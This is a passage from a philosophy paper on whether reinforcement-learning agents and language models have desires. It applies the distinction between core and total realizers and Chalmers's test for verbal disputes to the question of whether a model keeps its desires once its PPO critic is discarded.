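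Sometimes both sides use the distinction between core and total realizers and still disagree. Thompson and Cosmelli (2011), in *Brain in a Vat or Body in a World?*, distinguish the core realizer of an experience from its total realizer and from background conditions, as Block and Wilson do. But they reject the view, which Block defends elsewhere, that the minimal basis of experience lies entirely within the brain. On that view, the experience would occur without a body if the right brain state came about, even through chance movements of particles.

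Thompson and Cosmelli ask what it would take to keep a brain working normally in a vat. The vat would need something like a circulatory system to deliver oxygen and glucose to each region as its activity changed, and to remove waste. A brain's needs depend on its own activity, so the brain and the vat would have to regulate each other. To have normal perceptions, the brain would also need artificial senses that responded as it moved them. Thompson and Cosmelli conclude that any vat that could do all this would really be a body. They add that a brain that went through the same states without a body would not have experiences, just as a disembodied stomach would not digest.

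One could accept everything Thompson and Cosmelli say about the vat and still call it a background condition, though a very complicated one. They grant that experience may depend only on the state of the brain even if we could never separate the brain from a body. They mainly claim that we can't *explain* consciousness by looking at neurons alone, whereas the view they oppose concerns what suffices for an experience. The two sides also disagree about what a perceptual experience is. If it is an interaction between an organism and its surroundings, as Thompson and Cosmelli believe, its realizer must include the body, but if it is an internal state, its realizer may be just the brain.

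Thompson and Cosmelli use the word "core" differently from Block. They take Block's core basis to be the minimal basis that suffices for an experience, but in his discussion of the face area, Block says that only the total basis suffices.

Removing an ambiguity can refute a particular argument without settling the wider dispute. Some philosophers argue that wide realizers explain things that purely neural ones can't. Nothing about a pattern of firing neurons seems to explain why someone is having a visual experience rather than an auditory one. If the realizer includes how her sensations change as she moves, they say, that explains why the experience is visual. For instance, moving her eyes changes what she sees but not what she smells.

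Dung, in *Against the explanatory argument for enactivism*, replies that "material realizer" can mean two things. If it means only the low-level physical details, then adding details about the person's body and surroundings doesn't explain the experience either. If it means those details as part of a higher-level theory, then a theory about what the neurons do can explain the experience just as well. So the argument fails on both readings, though Dung does not claim that this refutes the wider view and leaves aside other evidence for it.

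The ambiguity matters for agents too. The number 5 in the critic's table helps explain what an agent wants only when we know that the algorithm treats it as an estimate of future reward.

Dung also distinguishes what determines a state's content from what realizes the state. He argues that a person's surroundings can help determine what her experience represents without being part of the process that underlies the experience. Wilson, by contrast, treats the case of the planet with XYZ in its rivers as a reason to give beliefs and desires wide realizers. If Dung is right and his point also applies to desire, a reward function outside the agent could help determine what the agent desires without being part of the desire's realizer. The reward function is harder to exclude from the realizer if Wilson is right.

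### Doing without the word "desire"

We need a way to tell which of these disagreements are about the agent and which are about words. William James described people arguing about whether a man goes round a squirrel when he walks round a tree and the squirrel moves around the trunk, keeping the tree between them. He does if "go round" means being north of the squirrel, then east, south and west of it, but not if it means passing its front, sides and back, because its belly always faces him. Once people distinguish these two senses, they no longer have anything to disagree about.

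Chalmers, in *Verbal Disputes*, counts a dispute as verbal if it arises wholly because the parties disagree about the meaning of some term. He proposes a test for such disputes called the method of elimination:

1. Stop using the disputed term, along with any undisputed synonyms.
2. Look for a sentence in the remaining vocabulary that the parties still disagree about. This disagreement must not itself be verbal, and it must be part of the original dispute.
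3. If there is such a sentence, the original dispute was not wholly verbal. If there isn't, it was, except in some unusual cases.

Two people who disagree about whether someone is a murderer may also disagree about whether he used a knife on the victim, so their dispute is not just about the word "murderer". But people who disagree about whether Pluto is a planet may agree about everything else to do with Pluto, in which case their dispute is only about the word "planet". Whether a dispute is verbal therefore depends on the people as well as the sentence they disagree about.

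Chalmers also explains when one disagreement is part of another. Roughly, if the parties came to agree that the new sentence was true, they would agree that the original was true, and likewise for false. He excludes cases where this happens only because they have settled how to use the disputed word. People might stop arguing about Pluto if they agreed that astronomical terms should suit the needs of science, but that would not show that they had been arguing about Pluto itself.

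Ines and Tom's dispute about the chess program is verbal. If they avoided the words "desire", "want" and "goal", both would accept Ines's point that reversing the critic's estimates would make the program steer towards lost positions, and Tom's point that the critic would not produce a move on its own. Tom's dispute with the friend who called the policy a background condition is also verbal. They expect the same numbers from a critic that learns from recordings and disagree only about whether those numbers amount to a desire.

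Chalmers points out that people can also *agree* only verbally, and the reconciling argument makes such agreement more likely. Ines and Tom might both accept the sentence "The critic is the core realizer." But if Ines means that the critic does only one job, and Tom means that he would look there first to explain a bad move, they agree on little besides the wording. In a program like AlphaZero, whose critic and policy share most of their layers, Tom could be right and Ines wrong.

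### When a model loses its critic

If a language model learned through PPO to give helpful answers and its developers then discarded the critic, an action theorist would say that the model still wants to give helpful answers, while a reward theorist would say that it no longer does. Do they disagree about anything more than the word "want"?

Chalmers calls one version of his test the subscript gambit. It applies to disputes in which each side offers a definition, and it replaces the disputed term with two new ones, one for each definition. Let desire₁ be a disposition to bring something about, and let desire₂ be a standing state that treats something as a reward or predicts that it will be rewarding. If nothing left in the model drives its learning, both theorists can agree that it has a desire₁ to give helpful answers but no desire₂, and they can also agree about everything it will write.

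They may not know whether the policy contains its own estimates of reward, as the "value neurons" in Xu and colleagues' experiments might suggest. Researchers can investigate that without using the word "desire". But it isn't part of *this* dispute, because the action theorist would say the model has a desire whatever the researchers found. It could be part of a dispute between two reward theorists, if they agreed on what such an estimate would have to do to count as a desire.

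The two theorists may also disagree about people, since an action theorist might doubt Arpaly and Schroeder's claim that the human reward system is the common cause of desire's familiar effects. That is a question for neuroscience. But even if the evidence convinced the action theorist, he would change his mind about the language model only if he also decided that "desire" should refer to that common cause or something like it. So by Chalmers's standard, their disagreement about human brains does not make their dispute about the language model any less verbal.

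Chalmers's discussion of free will suggests that the two theorists might disagree about more than the word "desire". People who define freedom differently may also disagree about whether anyone could be morally responsible if earlier causes determined everything we do. Similarly, the action theorist might think that preventing the deployed model from doing what it is disposed to do would be bad for it, and the reward theorist might disagree. We might then have to repeat the test with "bad for". If they both thought that nothing could be bad for a system without feelings, and that the model had none, this disagreement would disappear too.

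The test gives a mixed result for the dispute between people who identify desire with the core and people who identify it with the total realizer. Both sides can accept that both kinds of state exist. But they might still disagree about which kind is more useful for explaining and predicting the behavior of agents with different designs. If critics were like the grids in Pober's display devices, we could learn a lot about an agent from its critic, whatever else the agent contained. There is some reason to doubt this, because in a program like AlphaZero the critic's influence on the next move depends on whether the search is on. Researchers could settle this disagreement by comparing agents, without using the word "desire".

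Someone could object that we failed to find more disagreements because we ran out of words. If a language had only one moral term, "good", people who stopped using it would still have moral disagreements but could no longer state them. Chalmers calls this vocabulary exhaustion. He thinks it is rare in English and affects only especially primitive concepts.

Functionalists can't easily claim that desire is one of these concepts. Since a Ramsey sentence contains no mental terms, a functionalist should be able to say what matters about desires without using the word. The objection is more plausible if desire depends on pleasure or some other feeling. Two people who stopped using "desire" could still disagree about whether the agent felt anything, but if they also stopped using "feel" and its synonyms, they might have no way to state their disagreement. Similarly, we can ask what G.K.'s experience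 is like without using the word "conscious". If we also give up phrases such as "what it is like", there may be no other way to put the question, but that would not make it a question about words.

Cohnitz (2020) writes in *Verbal Disputes and Deep Conceptual Disagreements* that the right response to a merely verbal dispute seems to be to declare it over. That would often be good advice for the action theorist and the reward theorist. But Chalmers notes that disputes about words can have serious consequences when a law, contract or promise contains the disputed word. Suppose that a company promised not to frustrate the desires of its language models. Even if people agreed about exactly how a model worked after its developers had discarded the critic, they would have to decide whether it had any desires before they could say whether the company had kept its promise.
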